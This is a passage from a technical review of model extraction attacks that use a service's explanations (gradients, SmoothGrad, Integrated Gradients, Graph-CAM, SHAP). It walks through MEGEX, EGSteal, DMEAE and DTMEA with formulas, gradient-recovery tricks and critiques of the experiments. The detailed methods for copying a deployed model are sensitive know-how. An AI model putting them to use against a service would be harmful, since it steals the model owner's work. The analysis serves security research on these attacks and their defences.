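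Gradients saved fewer queries in some cases when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's. They still reduced the number of queries tenfold with a VGG11 surrogate and a ResNet-18 target, but helped very little with the architectures swapped. They saved more when the adversary had no real images and sent Gaussian noise. On the MNIST convolutional network, 10 gradient queries on noise gave 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries gave 71%.

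Milli and colleagues then had the target return SmoothGrad maps instead of plain gradients and found "practically no difference" in the number of queries. They averaged the gradients at 10 noisy copies of each image and chose the noise level that gave the clearest maps. On MNIST that level was 1,000 times the standard deviation of the data, so the noisy copies were very far from the digit in the query. On CIFAR-10 no level gave a clear map, and they used one standard deviation.

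The result shows that an adversary can benefit from smoothed gradients. It doesn't settle whether the adversary needs to know about the smoothing, because the paper doesn't state whether the surrogate's gradients were plain or smoothed during training. If they were smoothed, the surrogate's explainer matched the target's, but if they were plain, the experiment is a rare test of a mismatched explainer, and the mismatch didn't hurt the attack.

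### MEGEX and the choice of queries

MEGEX is for an adversary who has no suitable images. It alternates between training a generator and training a surrogate. The generator turns random noise into images and learns to produce ones on which the surrogate's predictions differ from the target's. The surrogate learns to match the target's predictions on those images.

Training the generator requires knowing how the disagreement $L(x)=\ell(f(x),\hat f(x))$ changes with each pixel, where $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ the surrogate and $\ell$ the loss. By the chain rule,

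$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_j}\nabla_x f_j+\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat f_j}\nabla_x\hat f_j\right)$$

where $j$ runs over the classes. The adversary can compute everything here except the target's gradients $\nabla_x f_j$. An earlier attack called DFME (data-free model extraction) estimates $\nabla_x L$ by nudging the image in a random direction and querying again. MEGEX takes the target's gradients from the service's explanations and computes $\nabla_x L$ exactly.

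In the first version of their study, Miura and colleagues used MEGEX to copy a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 into a ResNet-18. The copy reached 92.3% accuracy after 20 million queries, compared with 80.6% for DFME. In their review, Oksuz and colleagues report similar figures from a later version. DFME reached 81.13% accuracy at 20 million queries, while MEGEX reached the same level at 2.5 million and 91.61% at 20 million.

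Skipping the extra query explains little of this eightfold saving, since DFME sends seven batches of images in each round of training and MEGEX sends six. The rest must come from the quality of the gradient. DFME's estimate is right on average, but each individual estimate lies along a random direction. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with an average cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude.

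Several details of the first version make the advantage look less general. The DFME paper had reported 88.1% for its attack on CIFAR-10, so the reproduced baseline was weak, and against the original figure the gain falls from 11.7 points to 4.2. When Miura and colleagues switched the loss from a distance between reconstructed logits (a network's scores before their conversion to probabilities) to KL divergence, both attacks reached only 72.1%. They attribute this to exact gradients that were too small to train the generator. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, both attacks reached 92.5% with the logit loss. Miura and colleagues also restarted any run still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries, so the averages leave out failed runs.

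MEGEX also needs a signed gradient for every class, because its formula sums over all of them. For CIFAR-10, each reply must therefore contain ten gradients, or 30,720 numbers. A service that explains only the predicted class returns just one of the ten. A service that returns magnitudes, as in the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, omits the signs the formula needs.

### SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in MEGEX

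Services often process gradients to make them easier to read. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) tested how this processing affects the attack in *MEGEX*, a follow-up with the same main title. For SmoothGrad, the adversary put the returned map into the formula as if it were a plain gradient. For Integrated Gradients, it sent two queries and tried to convert the replies into one gradient. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy. The 80.6% comes from the 2021 study, which used the same architectures, loss and query budget.

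| What the attack used | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | Fashion-MNIST, 5 million | SVHN, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | High from early on, as with full access to the target's gradients | Level with most others | Level with the others |
| SmoothGrad, 25 copies | About 60% | Same as plain gradient | Same |
| SmoothGrad, 10 copies | About 40% | Same as plain gradient | Same |
| SmoothGrad, 1 copy | About 40% | Slightly lower | Same |
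| Integrated Gradients, converted | About 40% | Lower, and falling after 1.5 million | Same |
| No explanation (DFME) | 80.6% in 2021 | Same as plain gradient | Same, slightly slower |

On CIFAR-10, the adversary who treated SmoothGrad as a gradient did worse than one who ignored explanations. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai had concluded from an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment that smoothed gradients hinder training.

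Oksuz and colleagues summarise the later version of MEGEX as finding SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients useful on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN and less effective on CIFAR-10. The 2022 results support a weaker claim. On Fashion-MNIST, SmoothGrad only matched DFME, which uses no explanations, and Integrated Gradients did worse. On SVHN, even random images from an untrained generator produced a good surrogate, so the experiment couldn't have detected a benefit from any explanation. The paper reports fidelity only for Fashion-MNIST, where it hardly differed between methods.

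### Why smoothing hurt one attack and not the other

Milli and colleagues also ran SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 with 10 copies. Their noise was one standard deviation of the data set, or about a quarter of the pixel range, compared with a tenth in the MEGEX tests. The outcomes therefore probably differ because the two attacks use the reply differently.

Milli's surrogate is trained to match each map as well as the prediction, and errors in individual maps can average out over training. MEGEX instead subtracts the surrogate's gradient from the target's. Suppose that the models have one output, the loss is $|f-\hat f|$ and the target's output is the larger. Then $\nabla_x L=\nabla f-\nabla\hat f$. If the target's gradient is $(3,-2)$ and the surrogate's is $(2.8,-2.1)$, the generator should move the image along $(0.2,0.1)$. If the service returns the target's gradient at half its size, $(1.5,-1)$,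 the difference becomes $(-1.3,1.1)$, which moves the image towards inputs on which the models agree more, even though the returned gradient has the right direction. The problem gets worse as the surrogate improves, because the true difference shrinks and the error doesn't.

SmoothGrad changes both the direction and the scale of the gradient. With one noisy copy of the image, the service returns the exact gradient at a different image from the one queried. Averaging over more copies reduces the random part of the error, which fits the rise from about 40% to about 60% on CIFAR-10, but the average still approximates the gradient of a smoothed version of the target model.

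The logit loss can magnify the error in scale. The adversary divides the gradient of a class probability $f_j$ by $f_j$ to convert it into a gradient for the logits. Suppose that $f_j$ is 0.0001 at the query image and 0.01 at a noisy copy, and that the gradient of $\log f_j$ is the same at both. The gradient of $f_j$ is then 100 times larger at the copy. If the explanation uses only that copy, the adversary's result is 100 times too large. If it averages 25 copies and the other 24 have the original probability, the result is about five times too large.

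Miura, Shibahara and Yanai conclude that harder data sets require more exact gradients. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the loss, because they used the logit loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and KL divergence on Fashion-MNIST, where the formula contains no division by the target's probabilities. The networks were also smaller on Fashion-MNIST. Running SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 with both losses would help distinguish these possible causes.

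The SmoothGrad runs nearly test what happens when an adversary guesses the explanation method wrong, since the target used SmoothGrad and the attack assumed another method. But they don't include an adversary who knows the service runs SmoothGrad and adapts the attack, for instance by smoothing the surrogate's gradient as well. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy came from the adversary's assumption and how much from information that SmoothGrad removed.

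### Converting Integrated Gradients back into a gradient

An Integrated Gradients explanation differs in direction from the plain gradient far more than its heat map suggests. In the Japanese report *ReLUニューラルネットワークにおけるIntegrated GradientのVanilla Gradientへの帰着*, the same Miura and two colleagues (三浦, 権 and 長谷川, 2021) measured this difference on the 10,000 MNIST test images. They scaled each explanation to length 1 and took the distance between the two, which is 0 for identical directions, 2 for opposite ones and about 1.41 for random ones. The average was 1.24 for a ResNet-18 and 1.62 for a two-layer network, whose explanations were therefore further apart than random directions.

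A likely reason is the image preprocessing. Subtracting the average brightness made the black background negative, so multiplying by the pixel value flipped the sign of the score for most of the image. An adversary who used these scores as gradients would often change pixels in the wrong direction.

The same report shows how to undo the change. Take a zero baseline and compare the reply at $x$ with the reply at a slightly shrunken input $\alpha x$. The two integrals cover the same path except for the last stretch from $\alpha x$ to $x$. If that stretch lies in a single region of a ReLU network, the gradient is constant along it, and

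$$\mathrm{IG}(x)-\mathrm{IG}(\alpha x)=(1-\alpha)\,x\odot\nabla f(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. Dividing by $(1-\alpha)x$ gives the gradient, provided that no feature is zero. In the linear example, the replies at $(2,1)$ and $(1,0.5)$ are $(6,-2)$ and $(3,-1)$. Their difference is $(3,-1)$, and dividing by $(1,0.5)$ gives the weights $(3,-2)$. A network without bias terms needs only one reply, which the adversary divides by $x$.

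The conversion worked well on small networks. For a two-layer network with bias terms, the average distance between the recovered and true gradients was 0.025. The distance rose to 0.84 for a four-layer network and to 1.39 for the ResNet-18, where the recovered gradient was no better than a random direction. If the caller can also choose how many steps the service uses to approximate the integral, an exact version of the formula holds for almost any model. Using this version reduced the four-layer error to 0.012, but the ResNet-18 error was still 1.20.

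Miura and colleagues blame the loss of digits in subtraction. In one example from the ResNet-18, the gradient at the image itself was about ten billion times smaller than the gradients earlier on the path, so the two replies were almost identical and their difference was lost in rounding. A service has no reason to return enough digits to fix this, so knowing the method exactly may not help an adversary against a deep network.

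That would account for the poor results with Integrated Gradients in the 2022 MEGEX tests, but two simpler causes are possible. The paper's printed formula divides the difference between replies by the relative change in the input, but does not also divide by $x$. In the linear example this returns $(6,-2)$, which is gradient times input, but the attack needs the gradient, $(3,-2)$. If the code followed the printed formula, the adversary was using the wrong kind of explanation by accident. The relative change was also only $10^{-8}$, too small to alter an input stored in single precision. Unless the experiment ran at higher precision, both queries contained the same image. The tests are therefore weak evidence that Integrated Gradients protects a model.

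### Replications

Neither attack appears to have been replicated in 2025 or 2026. Oksuz and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026 and list 13 extraction attacks that use explanations. Of these, only Milli's attack and MEGEX put the reply into a formula as a gradient. The newest controlled study in the area, *Cutpurse* (2026), tests LIME and SHAP on tabular data, so it provides no evidence about the results for images.

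The figures above date from 2018 to 2024, and the largest target was a ResNet-34 that classified 32-by-32-pixel images. Nobody seems to have tested whether a gradient from a much larger model replaces as many queries.

Later work has also sought gradients that a service does not return. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) divides an image into patches of similar pixels, perturbs the patches, and uses the target's predictions to estimate its gradient for each one. This takes far fewer queries than perturbing every pixel separately. The attack then discards extreme values and normalises the rest. The adversary knows what these gradients mean because it computes them itself.

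## Attacks that train the surrogate to give the same explanations

An adversary can also use explanations as extra training targets. The surrogates of Milli and colleagues learned to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions, and another attribution can take the gradient's place. The adversary then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{x}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(\phi(f,x),\hat\phi(\hat f,x)\big)\Big]$$

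over the inputs $x$ that it has sent to the service. The loss $\ell$ compares the predictions of the target $f$ and the surrogate $\hat f$, $D$ measures the distance between their explanations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The adversary sees only the output of the service's explainer $\phi$. It has to choose the explainer $\hat\phi$ that it runs on the surrogate, and this is where a guess enters the attack.

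If the two explainers are identical and deterministic, a perfect copy of the target makes both loss terms zero. Changing $\lambda$ may then speed up or slow down training, but the perfect copy remains the best solution. If the explainers differ, a perfect copy can still have a large alignment loss, and training can lower the total loss by moving the surrogate away from the target.

In the running example, $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2+0.5$, the features are independent, with means 1 and 3 and variance 1. Suppose the service returns SHAP scores and the adversary mistakes them for gradients. Each feature's SHAP scores average zero over the data, so the alignment term pulls the surrogate's weights towards $(0,0)$, while the prediction term pulls them towards $(3,-2)$. With squared error in both terms and $\lambda=1$, the weights end up halfway between, and the surrogate is $1.5x_1-x_2-1$. If a positive output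 means approval, its fidelity is 84%. Training on the predictions alone would have copied the target exactly.

The choice of $\hat\phi$ also affects how much work training takes, because at every step the adversary must compute how the surrogate's explanation changes with its weights. This takes little computation for a method that only adds up features from the last layer, but GNNExplainer would have to fit a new mask for every graph at every step, and LIME can need thousands of model evaluations per input. An adversary who knows that the service runs GNNExplainer may still prefer a simpler method for the surrogate.

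### EGSteal

*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on mismatched explainers. Its attack, EGSteal, copies graph neural networks that classify molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The adversary doesn't need to know the service's explainer, only that each reply contains a label and importance scores, which is level 1 on the ladder.

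The surrogate always runs Graph-CAM, which is CAM applied to graphs. Let $F_{k,v}$ be the $k$-th feature of node $v$ after the network's last layer. The network averages each feature over the $n$ nodes and combines the averages with weights $w_k$ to get the score for a class:

$$y=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_v F_{k,v},\qquad E_v=\sum_k w_k F_{k,v}$$

$E_v$ is the Graph-CAM score of node $v$. The surrogate can compute it from quantities that it already has.

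The attack starts from a *shadow data set*, which is auxiliary data in the form of graphs. Ma and colleagues used 40% of each data set to train the target, gave 40% to the adversary and kept 20% for the final test. In the main experiments, the adversary queried the target with 30% of its share, or 12% of the whole data set, and recorded the label and node scores for each graph. If the explanation method scored edges, as PGExplainer does, the attack gave each node the average score of its edges.

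Next, the adversary creates more training graphs without sending more queries. EGSteal assumes that the low-scored part of a molecule has no influence on its class, so it drops nodes, alters edges or cuts out a subgraph there. The new graph keeps the old label, and the remaining nodes keep their old scores. On NCI109, one of the molecular data sets, fidelity was highest when the number of new graphs was 10% to 30% of the number of queries.

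The adversary then trains the surrogate on the original and altered graphs with the combined loss. For $\ell$ it uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For $D$ it uses a pairwise ranking loss, because different explainers put their scores on different scales. If the target scores three atoms 40, 10 and 5 and the surrogate scores them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, squared error would treat these as very different explanations, though both put the atoms in the same order. A standard ranking loss considers every pair of nodes that the target scores $E_u>E_v$ and adds

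$$\log\left(1+e^{-(\hat E_u-\hat E_v)}\right)$$

where $\hat E$ is the surrogate's score. The penalty is large when the surrogate puts the pair in the wrong order and small when it puts them far apart in the right order.

A ranking loss therefore removes the need to know the explainer's scale, but it can't correct for an explainer that measures a different quantity. In the running example, SHAP ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ on half of all inputs and below it on the other half, whereas the gradient always ranks it above. A surrogate trained on the SHAP rankings would still learn weights that are too close together.

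Using the wrong explainer could also leave the altered graphs with wrong labels. With Graph-CAM, the class score is the average of the node scores, so deleting a below-average node raises the class score if the other nodes' features stay the same. In practice they change somewhat, because nodes pass information to their neighbours, but the old label is still a reasonable guess. This reasoning doesn't carry over to other explainers. In *Can Subgraph Explanations Be Weaponized to Steal Graph Neural Networks?*, Nimase, Li and colleagues (2026) kept only this augmentation and applied it to yes-or-no masks. It often did worse than using no explanations, which they attribute to wrong labels.

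### Five explainers on the target

Ma and colleagues repeated the attack with five explainers on the target but kept Graph-CAM on the surrogate. They compared each result with that of a surrogate trained only on the target's labels. The targets and surrogates were graph isomorphism networks (GINs), a common type of graph neural network. Molecules in the NCI1 and NCI109 datasets are labelled by their activity against cancer cells, those in AIDS by their activity against HIV, and those in Mutagenicity by whether they cause mutations.

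The table gives the change in fidelity in percentage points. The figures in brackets, calculated from the paper's results, show how much of the Graph-CAM gain remains.

| Target's explainer | NCI109 | NCI1 | AIDS | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-CAM (matched) | +11.59 | +11.56 | +5.60 | +8.14 |
| Grad-CAM | +11.03 (95%) | +10.29 (89%) | +4.50 (80%) | +1.06 (13%) |
| Input gradient | +4.10 (35%) | +1.95 (17%) | +0.75 (13%) | +0.53 (7%) |
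| GNNExplainer | +3.35 (29%) | +2.29 (20%) | −1.15 (−21%) | +1.71 (21%) |
| PGExplainer | +3.59 (31%) | +2.09 (18%) | −1.55 (−28%) | +1.91 (23%) |

With Graph-CAM on both models, the attack gained 9.2 points on average. It gained 6.7 with Grad-CAM on the target and 1.5 to 1.8 with each of the other three explainers. On AIDS, an adversary facing GNNExplainer or PGExplainer would have done better on average to ignore the explanations. Most of the benefit disappeared when the target used a non-CAM method, although Ma and colleagues conclude that EGSteal generalises well across explainers.

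They also suggest that Graph-CAM and Grad-CAM did best because the surrogate itself ran Graph-CAM. That is plausible, but the table can't establish it, because each row changes both the information in the reply and how closely the target's explainer matches the surrogate's. Graph-CAM might simply be the most useful explanation to receive.

### Why Grad-CAM usually worked

Grad-CAM is a different method by name, but on these networks it should produce almost the same ranking as Graph-CAM. In place of $w_k$ it uses a gradient averaged over the nodes, and from the formula for $y$ that gradient is $w_k/n$ at every node. The Grad-CAM score is therefore

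$$\max\left(0,\;\sum_k\frac{w_k}{n}F_{k,v}\right)=\frac{1}{n}\max(0,E_v)$$

which is the Graph-CAM score divided by the number of nodes and cut off at zero. Division doesn't affect the ranking, but the cut removes the order among nodes that count against the class.

Suppose a molecule's four atoms have Graph-CAM scores of 2, 1, −1 and −4. Grad-CAM gives them 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. Five of the six pairs of atoms keep their order, and the last two atoms tie. If half of the atoms in a 30-atom molecule have negative scores, 105 of the 435 pairs tie, so the adversary still learns the order of about three-quarters of the pairs. If every score is negative, the adversary receives a map of zeros.

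This explains the good results on NCI109, NCI1 and AIDS but makes the failure on Mutagenicity surprising. One clue is how well the target's explanations agree with those of a surrogate trained on labels alone. Ma and colleagues measure agreement as Kendall's tau multiplied by 100, where tau is the share of node pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Subtracting the reported gains from the final values gives the agreement for the labels-only surrogate. On NCI109 it is 12.9 for both explainers, and on NCI1 the two values are within a quarter of a point. On Mutagenicity it is 22.5 for Graph-CAM and 2.7 for Grad-CAM, so the two methods seem to have produced very different rankings on this target even without EGSteal.

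Blank or nearly blank maps are a possible cause. The average Graph-CAM score equals the class score, so if the class score is negative, at least one node's score must be negative, and most may be. A two-class network can give both classes negative scores because only the difference between them decides the label. The effect of blank maps would then depend heavily on how the loss treats ties. If the loss skips tied pairs, the surrogate would learn nothing from a blank map. If it tries to make tied nodes equal, it would push the surrogate to ignore real differences between atoms.

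Counting the zeros in the Mutagenicity maps would test this explanation. If it is right, an adversary who recognises that the service sets negative scores to zero could recover some of the gain by leaving tied pairs out of the loss. The code may instead have computed Grad-CAM at a different layer, in which case the formula above doesn't apply.

### What the gradient map contains

The same algebra raises a problem for the gradient results. The paper defines a node's gradient score as the length of the vector of derivatives of the class score with respect to the node's last-layer features, after setting negative entries to zero. On a network that averages its nodes, the derivative for feature $k$ is $w_k/n$ at every node, so all nodes in a molecule get the same score and cannot be ranked. Replacing the linear output layer with a nonlinear one would not change this, because each node would still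 influence the prediction only through the average.

Yet the trained surrogates reached an agreement of 47 to 65 with the target's gradient maps, which is impossible if every node ties, so the experiment must differ somewhere from the printed formulas. The code may have taken gradients at an earlier layer or at the input, where they vary between nodes, or the network may have pooled its nodes differently.

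The gradient row is still evidence that the adversary gained little from some kind of gradient map. But we can't say how that map related to Graph-CAM, or whether the adversary could have gained more from it by using another explainer on the surrogate.

### Agreement without fidelity

A surrogate that gives the same explanations as the target might also give the same predictions. The next table lists the surrogates' agreement after the attack, on the same scale, where 100 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation.

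| Target's explainer | NCI109 | NCI1 | AIDS | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-CAM | 35.6 | 42.4 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.6 | 42.1 | 61.7 | 22.5 |
| Input gradient | 52.3 | 47.0 | 56.2 | 65.2 |
| GNNExplainer | 20.3 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 28.0 |
| PGExplainer | 64.1 | 69.1 | 49.4 | 58.8 |

The highest agreement in the table is 69.1, for PGExplainer on NCI1. If there were no ties, the surrogate put about 85% of node pairs in the same order as the target. The surrogate's fidelity rose by only 2.09 points. With Graph-CAM on the same data set, agreement was much lower, at 42.4, but fidelity rose by 11.56 points.

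A ranking of atoms restricts the prediction only slightly. Suppose the target gives three atoms Graph-CAM scores of 2, 1 and −1. The class score is their average, 0.67. A surrogate with scores of 1, 0 and −2 has the same ranking but a class score of −0.33. If a positive class score means that the molecule is active, the two models make opposite predictions. The surrogate can also reorder its atoms without changing their average score, so it can learn to imitate an explainer's ranking while its predictions stay the same.

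When alignment helps, it probably does so by steering the surrogate towards features that the target uses. PGExplainer's explanations may help less in this way because they come from a separate small network trained across many graphs. If that network learned a simple rule, such as giving high scores to certain types of atom, the surrogate could reproduce the rule without learning much about the classifier. With GNNExplainer, agreement stayed low even after training, perhaps because the method fits a new mask for each prediction and the results vary too much to learn.

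High explanation agreement also came with little gain in fidelity when the explainers matched. Against a graph convolutional network (GCN) trained on NCI1, EGSteal raised agreement from 10.7 to 37.0 but fidelity by only 0.54 points. A paper that cites similar explanations as evidence of successful extraction should therefore also report fidelity.

### How much of the loss comes from a wrong guess

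The experiments give clear evidence that the target's explainer matters and weaker evidence about why. On NCI109, the label-only baseline averaged 74.40% fidelity over five runs, with a standard deviation of 5.00. If we treat the runs as independent, the 4.10-point gain with gradient maps has a standard error of 2.3, so it could be due to chance. Switching the target from Graph-CAM to gradients lowers fidelity by 7.49 points, with a standard error of 0.7. This result is much more certain because the comparison doesn't involve the noisy baseline.

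Across all four data sets, the same calculation gives only two clear gains among the 12 results for gradients, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Both are on NCI1 and are little more than two standard errors from zero. The two losses on AIDS are within two standard errors of zero. An adversary who aligns a Graph-CAM surrogate with one of these explainers may get a small benefit, but most of the results are also compatible with no benefit.

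EGSteal's surrogate used the same explainer throughout, so the results can't separate the effect of mismatched explainers from that of a poor explanation. A crossed design, which varies the explainer on both models, would separate them. One baseline comes close to a missing case. Ma and colleagues adapted Milli and colleagues' gradient attack to graphs, using gradient explanations on both target and surrogate. Its fidelity differed from the label-only baseline's by +1.33 points on NCI109, +0.32 on NCI1, −0.05 on AIDS and +0.14 on Mutagenicity.

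All four figures are lower than EGSteal's gains with gradients on the target and Graph-CAM on the surrogate. Knowing that the service returned gradients, and matching them, didn't help this adversary. This suggests that the gradient maps contained little useful information, as they would if every node had the same score. But the attacks differed in more than the explanation method, because the gradient baseline aligned explanations directly and, unlike EGSteal, had no altered graphs.

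The missing augmentation also affects the first table. EGSteal differs from the label-only baseline in both the alignment loss and the altered graphs, so the gains don't measure the effect of explanations alone. Ma and colleagues removed each component in turn and found that removing alignment usually hurt most. These tests used the default explainer, Graph-CAM. With PGExplainer on the target, the small remaining gain could come from the alignment, more accurate labels on the altered graphs, or simply more training data.

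How much an adversary loses by guessing the wrong explainer also depends on the target model. Even with matched explainers, EGSteal beat the label-only baseline by only 0.54 points on NCI1, 0.60 on AIDS and 1.64 on Mutagenicity when it attacked GCNs with GIN surrogates. The baseline was already between 85% and 92%. On such a target, a wrong guess can forfeit very little gain from explanations, although it could still push fidelity below the baseline. The large losses in the first table come from GIN targets, where explanations helped much more.

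Changing the auxiliary data can reduce agreement between the target's and surrogate's explanations as much as changing the explainer. In a test where both models used Graph-CAM, agreement fell from 35.6 when the adversary attacked the NCI109 target with NCI109 molecules to 6.7 when it used molecules from the AIDS data set.

### What a better-informed adversary could do

EGSteal probably understates the value of knowing the explainer, because its ranking loss discards information that an adversary with that knowledge could use. The average of the Graph-CAM scores is the target's class score, apart from any constant in the output layer. An adversary who receives a hard label and an unnormalised Graph-CAM map can therefore recover how strongly the target favours the class, but only if the adversary knows or correctly guesses that the scores are Graph-CAM.

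On NCI1 and Mutagenicity, an adversary with a mismatched explainer would have done better with prediction scores than with explanations. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, GNNStealing, an earlier attack that learns from the target's prediction scores and uses no explanations, reached 80.4% fidelity on NCI1 and 85.1% on Mutagenicity. EGSteal reached 78.2–78.5% on NCI1 and 81.2–82.6% on Mutagenicity when the target used gradients, GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. Nobody seems to have tested how EGSteal would perform if the adversary recognised Graph-CAM and used the scores' actual values.

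An adversary who doesn't know the explainer can limit the harm from a mismatch by holding some of the target's replies out of training. It can train surrogates with different values of $\lambda$, including zero, and choose the one that agrees best with the held-out labels. It could choose $\hat\phi$ the same way. With 100 held-out replies and a fidelity near 80%, each estimate has a standard error of about four points, so the adversary could detect many of the ten-point differences between explainers but not the two-point ones. Ma and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100 on NCI109 with matched explainers and found that more alignment generally improved fidelity, up to a point. With a mismatched explainer, the best value might be much smaller.

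### Replication and later versions

The EGSteal figures above come from the June 2025 version of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Its later title is *Do Explanations Increase the Risk of Decision Logic Leakage?*, and the abstract describes the same combination of alignment and augmentation.

Muñoz and Dong, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Defensive Mechanisms Against Model Extraction Attacks*, reproduced EGSteal on the same data sets and report a close match with the original results. Surrogates that learned from explanations again copied the target better than those from ordinary query-based attacks. The poster describes no test with different explainers, so it supports the overall gain from EGSteal but adds no evidence about the effect of a mismatch.

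### DMEAE and other image attacks

There is less evidence from images. *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents DMEAE, an attack for an adversary who has no suitable images. Like MEGEX, it trains a generator to produce the queries, but uses the explanations in an extra loss term for the generator. Yan and colleagues tested it on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

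Oksuz and colleagues report that the target in DMEAE returned Grad-CAM or LIME explanations, and that the attack beat two data-free attacks that use only predictions. They don't say which explainer the surrogate used, so we can't tell which experiments, if any, had a mismatch between the surrogate's explainer and the target's.

Simple perturbations of the target's explanations also had little effect on DMEAE, changing the surrogate's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. This doesn't show that the adversary can use any explainer. A perturbation may leave most of an explanation's ranking intact, and random errors can average out over many images, whereas mistaking one explainer for another produces systematic errors, as in the SHAP example, that more data doesn't remove.

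The small change could also mean that explanations contributed little to DMEAE. A change of 0.65 would show that the attack tolerates perturbation well if removing the explanation loss lowered accuracy by ten points, but not if removing it lowered accuracy by only one point. Comparing DMEAE with other attacks doesn't settle this, because those attacks differ in more than the explanation loss. The 0.65 figure also measures accuracy rather than fidelity.

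Some attacks train the surrogate to predict the explanation directly, which avoids having to choose an explainer for it. For example, the surrogate might have a second output for the explanation and share its internal features between the two tasks. Oksuz and colleagues describe a multitask image attack of this kind, DTMEA, which used four attribution methods. It gained up to 1.25 points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100 over learning from predictions alone.

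A surrogate trained in this way doesn't need $\hat\phi$, so the adversary can't choose the wrong one. The surrogate still has to learn features from the explanations that help with prediction. Ma and colleagues adapted a related image attack, DET, which learns features by reconstructing the explanations. On NCI1, NCI109, AIDS and Mutagenicity, with GIN targets, DET's fidelity was 0.5 to 4.9 points lower than the label-only surrogate's. On three other molecular data sets, HIV, Tox21 and BACE, where the targets were larger pre-trained networks, it was 2.5 to 27.4 points higher. The classes in HIV and Tox21 are imbalanced, so a surrogate can reach high fidelity there by mostly predicting the more common class. DET was designed for images, where neighbouring pixels form shapes that an autoencoder can learn, so its mixed results on molecules may be due more to the adaptation than to the idea of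 reconstructing explanations.

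## Attacks that use explanations without naming the method

An adversary can learn from explanations without running an explainer on the surrogate. It can train the surrogate to predict the explanation as well as the label, or use the explanation to decide where to search for informative queries. Both approaches require knowing the form of the reply but not the method that produced the explanation. The service's choice of explainer can still affect the result, because some explanations contain more usable information than others.

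### The explanation as a second output

DTMEA, which Yan and others published in 2022, takes the first approach. A shared encoder $g$ feeds two heads, $h_1$ for the label and $h_2$ for the explanation map. In the notation of the previous section, a loss of this kind is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_x\Big[\ell\big(f(x),h_1(g(x))\big)+\lambda\,D\big(\phi(f,x),h_2(g(x))\big)\Big]$$

This loss uses $h_2(g(x))$ where the alignment loss used $\hat\phi(\hat f,x)$, the surrogate's own explanation. If the service switches from Grad-CAM to LIME, $h_2$ learns to produce different maps, and nothing else in the attack changes. Allana and colleagues report that the attack also works when the adversary's images don't overlap with the target's training data.

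DTMEA's gains over predictions alone are in accuracy rather than fidelity, and the largest was 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues consider this a cleaner comparison than most because the design stays the same with and without explanations. But they give only the largest gain on each data set, so every explainer may have added about nine points on CIFAR-10, or one may have done so while the others added nothing. The two reviews also disagree on the number of explainers. Oksuz and colleagues count four, while Allana and colleagues list three: the input gradient, Grad-CAM and the perturbation method MASK.

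The second head lacks the direct link between explanation and prediction that aligning the right explainer provides. The linear target $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2+0.5$ again shows the difference. If the service returns gradients, an adversary who aligns gradients learns both weights from one reply. A second head can reproduce the reply $(3,-2)$ with two constants, in which case the part of the surrogate that makes predictions learns nothing from it.

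When the service returned SHAP scores and the adversary aligned them with gradients, the copy's fidelity fell to 84%. With a separate head, the SHAP scores don't affect the prediction weights, so the adversary still copies the target exactly from its predictions.

In a deep network, the two heads still affect each other through the encoder. A map can therefore help, but it can also take up the encoder's capacity with features that aren't needed to predict the label.

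### Alignment and a second output compared

The best comparison of the two designs comes from research on evaluating explanations, not from an attack. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained surrogates to imitate a sentiment classifier for film reviews, with and without its explanations, and measured fidelity. Each explanation marked 10% of the words in a review as important. For alignment, they pushed the surrogate's attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different words, towards the marked words. For the second output, they trained the surrogate to predict which words were marked.

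The target was BERT, a pre-trained language model. The table gives the change in fidelity, in percentage points, relative to a surrogate trained on the same number of reviews without explanations. The LSTM is an older kind of network, used here without attention. Layer conductance applies Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer.

| Words marked by | Alignment, BERT surrogate, 1,000 reviews | Second output, BERT surrogate, 4,000 reviews | Second output, LSTM surrogate, 4,000 reviews |
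|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +2.4 | +2.4 | +7.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | +1.1 | +0.9 | +7.7 |
| Layer conductance | +0.8 | +0.5 | +8.4 |
| DeepLIFT | +0.5 | −1.6 | +3.7 |
| Gradient times input | +0.2 | +0.8 | +5.9 |
| Gradient length | +0.1 | +0.7 | +6.2 |
| LIME | −0.2 | +0.4 | +6.0 |
| Random choice | −0.9 | +0.5 | +4.7 |
| Misleading rule | −8.7 | −0.2 | +6.3 |

The alignment column resembles the EGSteal experiment, since the surrogate always uses attention as its explainer while the target's explainer varies. Attention, the matched explainer, did best. In EGSteal, we couldn't tell whether the matched explainer won because it matched or because it was more informative. Here the second output helps separate these two causes, because it has no explainer to match. With BERT, attention beat Integrated Gradients by 1.3 points under alignment and by 1.5 points as a second output, so its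 lead probably comes from the information in the explanation. The LSTM gives weaker support, since attention ranked third with 4,000 reviews and first with 8,000.

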